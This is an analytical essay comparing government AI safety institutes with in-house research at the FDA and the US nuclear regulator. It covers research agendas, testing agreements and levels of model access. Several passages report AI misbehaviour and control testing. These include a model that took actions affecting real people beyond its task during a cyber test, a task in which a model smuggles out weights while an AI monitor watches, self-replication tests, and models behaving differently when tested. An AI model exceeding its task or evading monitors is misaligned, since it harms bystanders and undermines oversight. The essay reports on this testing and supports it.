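# What government AI safety institutes can learn from regulatory science agencies' in-house research

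## What are AI safety institutes, and what is regulatory science?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two within about a week of each other in the autumn of 2023, and several other governments followed. Regulatory science is the research that gives a regulator the methods, standards and data it needs to judge a product or a hazard. Agencies that oversee medicines, vehicles, chemicals, nuclear plants and workplaces have employed their own scientists to do this research for decades.

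AI safety institutes and regulatory science agencies both exist because governments did not want to rely on manufacturers' claims about what their products do. At an older agency, a crash test or toxicity study can lead to a new rule, a refusal to approve a product, or a recall. An AI safety institute mostly passes its findings to a developer, a minister or the public, none of whom has to act on them.

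### The institutes and their names

The British body grew out of a taskforce that the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023, with an initial £100 million in funding. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lists three names it had within months: Foundation Model Taskforce, Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute. The prime minister announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee.

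The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document, followed a week later. It set the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. An evaluation here is a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. Testers might check whether a model makes it easier for an attacker to cause real harm, whether its safeguards hold up against a determined user, or whether it can deceive its operators. The work concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government admitted that the term is contested, and it kept narrow systems in scope where they could do great harm.

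Ministers were explicit that the institute is not a regulator and does not determine regulation. Its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, it does not certify any system as safe, and it takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. It depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, and the UK government hoped they would extend the offer to the institute. This is voluntary access, which a firm grants and can withdraw. Under compelled access, the law entitles a public body to demand a product or the data about it. Either kind can allow pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public.

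On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with the founding document, where biased outputs and discrimination were listed under one of four priorities for evaluation. But the institute still features a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people, and persuasion was also on the original list. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff.

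The American institute has also been renamed. In November 2023, at President Biden's direction, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in early 2024, and the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* also named Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. NIST (2025) confirmed that the center would stay within the agency.

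The latest change came from a presidential order at the end of September 2026 that renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as Leong (2026) reports in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses the new term too.

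The centre's main task, worded almost exactly as it was in 2025, is to be industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to the centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They also assess rival countries' systems and help industry write voluntary standards. The centre is also meant to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which would be an odd duty for a drug or vehicle regulator. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for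 AI safety* (2026).

Singapore was the other country to act early. In May 2024, as a summit on AI opened in Seoul, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* proposed a global network of safety institutes. Japan, South Korea and Canada set up institutes that year, and France and India followed in 2025. The European Union instead gave the technical work to its AI Office, which has legal powers that the national institutes mostly lack.

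### Regulatory science

The best-known definition of regulatory science comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines, medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco and much of the food supply. The products it regulates account for about 20 cents of every dollar that American consumers spend. The FDA's *Focus Areas of Regulatory Science* defines the field as "the science of developing new tools, standards, and approaches" for assessing the safety, efficacy (whether a product does what it is supposed to do), quality and performance of some of these products.

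The Institute of Medicine's *Defining Regulatory Science* (2011), a summary of a workshop on drug development, reported that no American regulator or standards body had yet officially defined regulatory science, and listed several unofficial definitions. One came from Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA's commissioner, who in 2009 referred to the science and tools for assessing a product's safety. The current definition also covers whether a product works and how well it is made.

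This work differs from other research in its purpose. According to the FDA, industry mainly develops products, and academia works on the underlying science. The agency's own researchers concentrate on test methods, models and the knowledge needed for evaluations. They produce laboratory assays, animal models, data-analysis software, and reference materials that laboratories can use to check their instruments. The agency uses these in its decisions, and companies use them when developing products.

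Regulatory science also differs from the review of a single application. Suppose a class of drugs sometimes injures the liver. A university group might work out the chemistry of the injury. A regulatory scientist would try to turn that chemistry into a test that predicts the injury reliably, that any competent company can run, and that gives results the agency can compare across drugs. A reviewer would then use one company's test results, along with the rest of its application, to decide whether its drug may go on sale.

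The FDA also distinguishes research from product decisions in an account of its research. Most of the work it describes is meant to fill gaps in scientific understanding that can make a standard difficult or impossible to write. Deciding on a product is a separate step, in which the agency must judge independently and impartially whether the product meets the standard. The two are still connected, because the agency calls the same body of science the basis for specific regulatory actions. Some laboratory work is also close to decision-making, such as confirmatory research, in which a regulator's scientists repeat a company's experiment or re-analyse its data to check a claim.

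AI safety institutes do several of these things without using the same terms. In the summer of 2026 the US centre studied a single product, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download and run. NIST has also published the centre's draft on how to evaluate "uplift", roughly the extra ability that a person gains from a model's help, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. That work would be regulatory science in the FDA's sense if there were a regulator to use it. A recent comparison by the AI Security Institute found that leading open models perform about as well at hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. This seems more like monitoring a whole market than either product assessment or regulatory science. Neither institute has a reviewer who uses the results to decide whether a model may go on sale.

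### Where the scientists sit

In-house research is done by government scientists inside a regulator, or in a public body whose task is to serve one. These scientists vary widely in how separate they are from the people who make the regulator's decisions.

Some government scientists work inside the regulator. As ABC News describes, staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars carrying test dummies into walls, then analyse and publish the data, and the same agency sets the national safety standards. Others work in a separate public body that advises the regulator. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health studies hazards at work and recommends exposure limits, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration decides whether to make a limit binding. A third group works in a measurement body that isn't attached to a regulator. NIST is the standard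 American example. It does research and testing and writes guidelines in fields from fire to forensic science, and it leaves it to others to turn any of this into law.

The US centre is easy to classify because it is part of NIST. How close it is to politicians is a separate matter from whether it has regulatory power. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House so that its leadership would be closer to decisions on AI. The move would bring the centre closer to the president without giving it, or anyone it advises, authority to refuse a product.

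The EU AI Office is at the other end. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models, so its technical staff work inside a regulator, as the crash-testers do.

The UK institute is harder to classify. It sits in a ministry and says it exists to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, which makes it mainly an advisory body. But the American workplace scientists have a particular regulator to advise, and the British government created no equivalent for frontier models when it founded the institute. The founding document lists regulators among the recipients of the institute's findings, along with policymakers, private companies, international partners and the public. The institute therefore lies somewhere between an advisory body and a measurement body, and gets more political attention than most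 measurement bodies.

### What counts as regulatory use

Bodies in such different positions need a common measure, and regulatory use suits a comparison with regulators. Evidence has had regulatory use if it made a difference to a decision on a specific product (such as an approval, a formal warning or a recall), a binding rule or limit (such as a vehicle safety standard), or a test method that an authority expects firms to follow. The evidence need not have decided the outcome alone.

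Test methods are the loosest of these categories. FDA regulations set standards, while FDA guidance recommends ways to meet them. A company may use a different approach if it can satisfy the agency, but in practice it has a strong reason to use the recommended test. The American draft on uplift has no such force, because NIST describes the standards that the centre helps industry develop as voluntary. The draft would meet the yardstick only if some authority came to expect developers to follow it.

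A developer's voluntary fix does not count. Suppose an institute's testers find a way around a model's safeguards and report it, and the developer closes the gap before release. The testers have had influence and the public may well be safer, but the developer was free to decline, and its competitors do not have to make the same repair. A briefing to ministers or an article in a leading journal also does not count unless it leads to a decision, a rule or an expected method.

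This test is demanding for bodies that never had regulatory powers, and it is fair to object that it is stricter than what the UK government promised, which was better-informed decisions by governments and companies and an early warning of the worst risks. By that standard, a private fix is a success. But the stricter test has two advantages. A rule or a recall leaves a public record that outsiders can trace back to the evidence, whereas a private fix may not. The test is also just as strict for the older agencies, whose laboratories can also produce sound work that no one acts on.

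### Earlier lessons from the FDA

People have compared AI oversight with the FDA for years, usually to argue for or against an "FDA for AI". The most detailed comparison is *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group. The report found the slogan too crude to build on and took no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It focused on how a regulator creates knowledge.

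The idea comes from Amy Kapczynski, a member of the project's advisory council, who has written that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company needs approval to market a drug and evidence to get approval, so it pays for research it might otherwise have skipped. It must also give the agency many internal documents, which the agency reworks for public release. The AI Now Institute adds that the FDA analyzes companies' data itself and sometimes contradicts their conclusions. This work depends on government scientists who can disagree with a manufacturer on technical grounds.

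The AI Now Institute had reservations about applying the FDA's approach to AI. Drug trials measure an agreed end point, but the makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test. The approach therefore suits particular applications better than the underlying models, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. The institute still judged approval before sale potentially the most powerful point of intervention, because the FDA's ability to act drops once a product is on the market. It saw no equivalent approval step for AI companies.

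Proposals of this kind focus more on approval powers than on laboratories. In the proposals that AI Now collected, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, and Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a government licence for deploying frontier models. The critics Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson also directed their criticism at licensing. Olaf Groth and his co-authors are a partial exception, since they wanted the overseer to have its own deep technical expertise. The emphasis on approval is understandable, because the power to refuse it makes companies produce evidence. But someone still has to devise tests that make different companies' evidence comparable, and to notice when the evidence is wrong.

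Licensing is not currently an option in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 keeps a voluntary period of early government access to certain frontier models and expressly forbids reading it as a licensing or clearance requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). The US centre can develop the tests, but under that order no American agency can make passing them a condition of release.

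## Who decides what gets researched?

Scientists inside a regulator can usually find out what the regulator needs to know by asking a colleague. Some agencies have made this a formal procedure, with memos and agreed deliverables, while others have the same person set the question and run the experiment. The AI safety institutes in London and Washington have no in-house licensing office, so they work from much broader instructions.

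### Written requests at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has an unusually formal procedure for deciding what to research. Congress created its research office in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, and only Congress can abolish it. The Act gives little direction on what to study. It leaves priorities largely to the commissioners who head the agency, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026).

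Most questions come from lower in the agency. The main route is a "user need request", a memo in which the director of a regulatory office, such as the one that licenses reactors, asks the director of research for a study or analysis. The NRC's *Planning, Control, and Management of Research Projects* requires the two sides to agree on the objectives, the deliverables and a project plan before work begins. Smaller questions can go through an informal request for assistance. The commissioners keep control through the budget, and can add or withdraw money for a particular project even after the year has started.

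The office had $80.7 million and the equivalent of 197 full-time staff in the 2021 financial year, according to the NRC's *FY2021-23 Planned Research Activities* (2021). About half of the money went on contractors and travel, so for much of this in-house research, government scientists specify and supervise work that others do. The plan lists the "drivers" behind each programme, many of which are numbered user needs. For example, a 2015 request supports a programme on flood hazards, where the existing tools were dated and sometimes too cautious. The researchers published technical reports, moved on to pilot studies, and planned to finish the guidance in 2023, eight years after the request.

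The process has had ordinary administrative problems. The NRC inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Process for Developing and Coordinating Research Activities* recommended involving senior managers earlier, so that both sides could understand a request and find the resources for it before it formally arrived. It also recommended a single tracking system and, surprisingly for a process built around its users, a way to collect feedback from the offices that had asked for the work.

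Some research starts without a request. The NRC's *Call for Anticipatory Research Projects* separates confirmatory research, which helps with licensing issues that are before the agency or will be soon, from anticipatory research, which prepares for later needs. (The NRC uses "confirmatory" to cover more than checking a company's claims.) The research office can start confirmatory work itself if it spots a concern.

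The NRC spends a modest amount on forward-looking research. Its "future-focused" projects generally last three years or less and cover subjects such as digital twins, which are computer replicas of physical equipment. Outside support for these projects came to about $1.8 million over three years, when the whole office was spending around $80 million a year. The agency spent more on university grants, awarding $7.3 million to 15 of more than 160 proposals in 2020 and $4.5 million to 11 of nearly 100 in 2021.

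The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who advise the commissioners, reviews the research programme as a whole. It used to do this every two years, as in the December 2021 review included in the NRC's *ACRS 2021 Letter Reports*, and now does it every three. In March 2025 it sent the commissioners its findings on 11 projects. It wanted the office to prepare better for new technologies and the applications they would bring, and to consolidate its guidance on radioactive releases from new kinds of reactor. Tappert (2025), in *Triennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program*, replied that the staff would "thoughtfully reflect" on the advice, which commits them to very little. But the committee can raise subjects that no licensing office has asked about.

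### One question, from memo to guide

An exchange from 2021 shows how a request can end up in a regulator's methods. It concerned burnup, the energy a plant extracts from each tonne of uranium before replacing the fuel. American plants could run fuel rods to an average of about 62 gigawatt-days per tonne, and the industry wanted to go well beyond that. The worry was that a reactor might lose its cooling water, in which case the metal tube around the fuel can overheat, swell and burst, and heavily used pellets can crumble into fine fragments that slide down the tube and spill out.

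The NRC's licensing office was revising Regulatory Guide 1.183, which companies use to calculate radiation doses from severe accidents. The guide contains tables of how much radioactive material would reach the containment building, and when. On 24 February 2021 the licensing office asked the researchers whether crumbling fuel made those tables wrong. The request was informal, so it was made without the memo between directors.

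The answer came on 20 July, when Esmaili (2021) reported in *Letter Report on Evaluation of the Impact of Fuel Fragmentation* that the tables still covered the worst case. His team had reviewed the literature and done rough calculations where needed. They expected no more than about 2% of the fuel to break up and escape from the rods. Steam would move too slowly to carry more than a small share of the fragments upwards, and the larger pieces could not get through the winding route to the containment. Fragments away from the hot core would also produce too little heat to release their radioactive contents. However, some gases might escape earlier, and fragments that piled up in a dry bed could still heat up. The licensing staff commented on the draft, and the researchers incorporated their comments into the final version.

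NRC slides list the letter among the research behind Revision 1 of the guide. That counts as regulatory use, though a finding that a method is still valid is much less visible than a new limit.

Five months is quick, but the researchers could build on earlier work. In 2012 the NRC had already reviewed more than 90 accident tests from eight programmes over 35 years, and international experiments at Studsvik in Sweden had since added tests on fuel above the American limit. Bales, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Research on Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, and Dispersal at High Burnup*, put this work into a form that licensing reviewers could use. Most usefully, they corrected an earlier staff paper that had linked the problem to burnup above 62. They warned reviewers not to treat that figure as the starting point, because pellets could crumble finely from about 55.

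Bales and colleagues knew the science was incomplete. They published anyway, with deliberately cautious thresholds, because fuel companies were already preparing their applications. The industry's commercial plans therefore strongly influenced when the research was needed. The work was still not a service to industry, because an office with the power to reject applications had asked the question.

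Other requests need new experiments. In 2004 the NRC sorted the electrical faults that a fire can cause in a plant's cables into three groups: likely, unlikely, and in need of more research. According to an NRC transcript, Mark Salley of the research office told an advisory subcommittee that a user need from the licensing office then led to a series of fire tests. Nowlen and Wyant (2008), at Sandia National Laboratories, reported on 78 small tests and 18 larger ones, which targeted the faults in the third group. The licensing office concluded, in the NRC's *CAROLFIRE and NRR*, that these faults were more likely than many of those in the unlikely group.

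### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to reorganise so that it could process licence applications faster. The agency announced the reorganisation in April 2026, and Morgan Lewis calls it its most significant since 1987. The NRC's *Changes Ahead* describes a structure built around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste, with licensing and inspection brought together in each area.

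The research office stayed outside that structure and still serves the whole agency. But staff are to rank research by its "expected contribution to critical licensing and oversight projects", according to the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*. The programme is also to be "right-sized", which usually means reduced, and to draw more on work by other agencies such as the Department of Energy. Relying more on that department is delicate because the 1974 Act separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, and the department is heir to the promotional side.

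The office will grow because it is taking over the agency's technical training, but it could still end up doing less research. In June 2026 the NRC still listed anticipatory work among the duties of the branch that studies electrical and control systems. Michael Franovich was due to become the office's director in July. A man of that name was among the licensing staff who received the 2021 letter on crumbling fuel, so the new director seems to know the side that requests research.

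The outside review looks more vulnerable. The same executive order reduced the advisory committee to the minimum the law requires, and the committee will do other work only if the commissioners direct it to, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*. In a March 2026 letter, the committee told the agency that it had "embraced" the instruction to concentrate on what is new and significant for safety in each application (NRC, 2026). NRC slides from that year list the committee's review of the research programme among letters issued before the order. On a three-year cycle, the next review would fall in 2028, but it may happen only if the commissioners ask for it.

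Together, these changes push the research programme towards the applications the agency already has. That could make the research more useful in the short run. But the changes also weaken the funding for anticipatory work and the committee's freedom to choose its own subjects, the two things that had offset the pressure to focus on current applications.

### Three arrangements at the FDA

The FDA's centres organise their science in different ways, and some of its laboratories are much closer to the reviewers than others.

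Research and review are closest at the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which oversees vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. Its researcher-reviewers run laboratories and also assess companies' applications. Suppose a virologist there notices that several vaccine makers measure the strength of their products in incompatible ways. She can work on a common test in her own laboratory without first persuading another office that the problem matters.

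This arrangement has drawbacks. When reviewers are short of time, they put off research first, because applications have deadlines and most experiments do not. Research therefore depends heavily on staffing, and the FDA's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the biologics programme from 1,730 full-time posts to 1,470. Researcher-reviewers are also most likely to notice problems in the fields they already know.

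The device centre's engineering laboratories turn their research into tools that others can use. The FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* publicly lists more than 100 test methods, computer models, datasets and other aids. Most are very specific. One measures the chemical vapours that new incubators for newborns give off, another tests whether a medical device keeps working near 5G equipment, and a third checks how well face masks fit children.

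The catalogue is meant for areas where no recognised standard or formally qualified tool exists yet, so gaps in the standards largely determine what gets researched, as requests do at the NRC. The laboratories' director has measured success by whether companies use the tools in their applications. This is a hard test for a research group, because a method could win prizes and be widely published but still count as a failure if no manufacturer used it.

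The catalogue can save a company the work of inventing a test, but the FDA warns companies that it has not judged whether any of these tools suits a particular use. A reviewer may still reject the result, though companies can ask for feedback before they apply.

The FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research opened in 1971 in Jefferson, Arkansas, far from the agency's headquarters in Maryland. It reports to the FDA's chief scientist rather than to any of the centres that review products. It has about 500 employees and more than 100 laboratories, according to the FDA's *2024 Annual Report* on the centre, and its job is to support the agency's current needs and anticipate future ones.

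Despite the centre's distance, about 90% of its active research protocols have a collaborator, and the FDA's drug centre accounts for 65% of the total. Only 3% are with the device centre, which has its own laboratories. These are signs of a real connection, but a collaborator is not the same as a reviewer with a decision to make. The annual report measures progress by the number of publications (122 in 2024), technical reports (42) and new protocols (44). The agency's tracking system also counts subscriptions to the centre's mailing lists. None of these figures shows how often reviewers relied on the centre's work, which is roughly what the device laboratories tried to measure.

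A distant laboratory with its own campus and staff does have one clear advantage. It can continue long animal studies, which would be hard to fit around a reviewer's deadlines, while the drug centre handles current applications.

### Institutes without a requesting regulator

The UK's AI Security Institute chooses its own research subjects within limits set by government. *Our Research Agenda* gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and to those that the most advanced models particularly worsen. The institute also looks for solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". This criterion resembles the FDA's reason for doing research that companies and universities have little incentive to do.

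The result is a list of six risk domains:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help someone do harm
- other criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that escape human control
- effects on society and the economy
- manipulation of people

The institute also works on better measurement methods and on mitigations. The mitigations include safeguards against misuse, controls that would hold even if a model tried to get round them, and alignment, which means getting a model to act in line with human values and intentions. The institute expects the list to change as it hears from governments, society and the security services, and it keeps some of its methods and objectives secret.

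The institute comes closest to having a user, in the NRC's sense, in its work on criminal misuse. It works with the Home Office and the police to identify how criminals might use AI. With government partners, it wrote requests for technical help with crimes, some openly harmful and others ambiguous, then reworded them to make a much larger set. It ran these on several models and had another language model grade each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. So far the tests have covered only single text replies. The institute passes the findings to developers, so that they can train models to refuse more reliably, and plans to share them with officials who decide where the police should focus.

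Some of the people waiting for the answer have some power, but the Home Office cannot refuse to license a model. When a model fails to refuse a request that it should, the developer can act on that finding most directly, and the same is true of most of what the institute finds out about individual models. The company being tested is therefore also the main user of the results. Fuel companies had plenty of influence over the NRC's timetable, but its research did not come to them as advice they were free to ignore.

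The institute's other two routes to influence are briefing governments and helping to write international protocols. Both could eventually lead to rules, but they don't give researchers a defined question whose answer would inform a decision, as the licensing office did in February 2021.

The US centre takes more direct instructions. Its standing priorities are national security risks and foreign systems, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told it to evaluate Chinese models, including how closely their answers follow the Communist Party's line. About ten weeks later, the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This closely resembled a user need request in form, since someone in authority asked for a particular piece of work and soon got it. But the White House was not deciding whether to approve the models, and it had a political interest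 in how American models compared.

When a request comes from above, a laboratory may have a user for its work but no regulatory question to answer. At the NRC, technical offices send each other memos, and the people who ask have to apply the answer themselves, so a vague or loaded question makes their own work harder. A politician who wants an evaluation for a speech can ask such a question without that consequence.

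### Software as a substitute for requests

A research body can also make tools that other people want and let those people decide how to use them. The UK institute did this in May 2024 when it released Inspect, free and open-source software for testing language models. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a set of problems, a procedure for having the model work on them, and a rule for scoring the answers. The procedure can be a single question or a long task in which the model uses other software. Because the parts are separate, another tester can run the same problems on a different model, or keep the model and change the scoring.

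Inspect is the closest thing the institutes have to the FDA's device catalogue. Both come from government laboratories and save outsiders from building everything themselves. Both can also make results easier to compare by letting different laboratories run the same test in the same way.

Inspect only partly resembles an item in the catalogue, which is usually a method for one narrow problem, such as the vapours from an incubator. Testers can use Inspect to build methods for many problems, and those methods may be good or bad. It does not define which abilities are dangerous or what score should stop a release.

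The difference in who receives the results matters more. A device maker can include results from an FDA tool in an application, which a reviewer will read, so the laboratories can check how often that happens. The UK institute can count downloads of its software and the organisations that adopt it, which are good signs that open-source software is useful to testers. But a developer that uses Inspect, even daily, doesn't have to show the results to anyone.

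### The price of waiting to be asked

The advantage of research done on request is that, before the work begins, someone has already agreed to read the answer. The NRC's researchers also know what form the answer has to take. A dose calculation needs a number or a yes-or-no answer, and a discussion of crumbling fuel that provided neither would not have helped the people revising the guide.

The weakness is that people ask about their current work, so the research agenda tends to lag when that work changes. In 2021 about 82% of the NRC research office's resources went to operating reactors and 8% to advanced ones. That was reasonable for an agency whose work mostly concerned existing plants, and the office was already developing computer codes for new designs. Five years later, advanced reactors were a national priority with their own office, and the advisory committee had been asking for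 better preparation.

The UK institute's work on autonomous replication is an example of what an institute can do when it chooses its own research. It built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without permission. In one of them, a model tries to smuggle out another model's weights, the numbers that make that model work, while it does a legitimate job and a second AI watches for signs of theft. These tests might not exist if the institute had waited for a British regulator to request them. Data protection, competition and financial regulators all deal with AI in some way, but a self-copying model is not obviously any one regulator's responsibility.

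But no authority has said in advance what it would do if a model passed them. Researchers who choose their own questions have to find a user for the evidence afterwards, and that user may want it in another form or want evidence about something else. They can also drift towards questions that are scientifically attractive or easy to measure. The institute's stated criteria give some protection against this, but they are broad, since many projects could claim to deal with severe harm.

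Speed complicates the choice for AI. The NRC's flood programme took years to get from request to guidance, which is tolerable for plants that will stand for decades. Guidance on a frontier model would be worthless after that long, since developers replace their models within months. The fuel question suggests that requests can be answered quickly if much of the science already exists. Decades of accident tests made a five-month answer possible, and researchers ran many of those tests before the industry had settled on the fuel it now wanted to use.

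The UK institute is building a stock of that kind. Its cyber team alone had more than 80 automated evaluations when it wrote the agenda, and it can run them quickly on a new model. If ministers or a regulator asked a precise question about such a model, the institute could probably answer it sooner than most of the older agencies answer theirs.

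## What access do AI safety institutes get, and who can withdraw it?

Neither the British nor the American institute can require developers to hand over a model for testing. Developers provide their models under agreements they are free to leave. The conclusions testers can draw depend on how much of the model they can see and which version they get.

### What each level of access allows

A tester with the least access uses the same public website or paid API as customers. This is a fair way to find out what an ordinary user can get from the product, but it doesn't reliably show what the model can do. If a request for an attack program fails, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the ability, was trained to refuse, or was blocked by a separate filter.

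For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to the *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Fable is for general use, and its filters block some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. A test of hacking ability run through Fable would therefore partly measure the filters instead of the model's ability.

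Developers therefore often give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets the testers estimate what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. In one such test, which the UK institute reported in August 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its cyber safeguards were off, and the testers deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This is evidence about the underlying model, but it doesn't show how often customers would see the same behaviour with the safeguards on.

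Capability tests are also limited because they usually establish only a minimum. In April 2026 the UK institute published results for Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the family. It was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The testers had capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at the cap, so a larger budget would probably have produced better results. But the simulated networks were easier targets than real ones. The institute, writing as UK AISI, concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network.

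Deeper access covers a model's internals, which are its weights and the calculations it performs as it produces an answer. With these, a tester can train the model further to see whether an apparently missing skill appears, or look for signs that it has detected a test and is behaving differently as a result. These methods are still imperfect, but a tester who sees only the model's replies can't use them. Anyone can do this work on an open model such as GLM-5.2, which the US centre assessed last summer, but a closed model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets.

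Testers can also ask for the developer's own test data. In its system card, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour had risen from "very low" to "low". Testers can run new experiments with access to the model alone, but they need the company's records to check whether this judgement follows from them and whether the company left out runs that went badly. This would be confirmatory research of the kind the FDA does.

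### The American agreements

The US centre announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. After the change of president, the centre renegotiated them to fit the new commerce secretary's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the agreements as ongoing, with updated memoranda of understanding.

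On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The main terms, outlined in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, allow the centre to evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

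The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This matters most for subjects such as weapons, where a good test question may be classified and only someone with classified knowledge can grade the answer.

By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public still couldn't use. That is a lot for such a small body, but the total doesn't show how many different models it tested or how thoroughly.

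NIST's announcement summarised the agreements but did not include their text. NIST did not say how long before release a developer must hand over a model, or whether the developer must offer every frontier model or can choose which ones. It also did not mention access to model internals or the company's own test records, what happens if testers find something alarming, or how either side can end the arrangement. These terms matter more than the number of evaluations. The published description would fit an agreement that gave testers three days with a model as well as one that gave them three months.

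Secrecy about data is one obstacle to deeper access. In March 2026 the centre partnered with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. If these methods work, a company might let outsiders run checks on material it would not send them.

Since June 2026, the United States has also had a separate route for government access, through the intelligence agencies. Under the president's executive order, participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before its first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified standard for which models are covered, which concerns hacking ability, and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists'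 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outside experts cannot catch the agency's mistakes.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework for this testing, but it didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read a draft and sent joint comments, according to Politico's reporting, summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked to remain free to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on users, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed. Regulators usually publish draft rules when they consult industry on them.

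### The British agreements

The UK institute has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Paul Sandle of Reuters that the institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from a Western company. He said only the United States could match that. He didn't say how much time the testers get or what they may see.

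Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have a research memorandum, one of two documents from 11 December 2025 that describe Britain's relationship with the company. It covers "foundational security and safety research" (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). A research partnership can teach government scientists a good deal about how a company's models work, but it is not a promise to give them the next model before customers get it.

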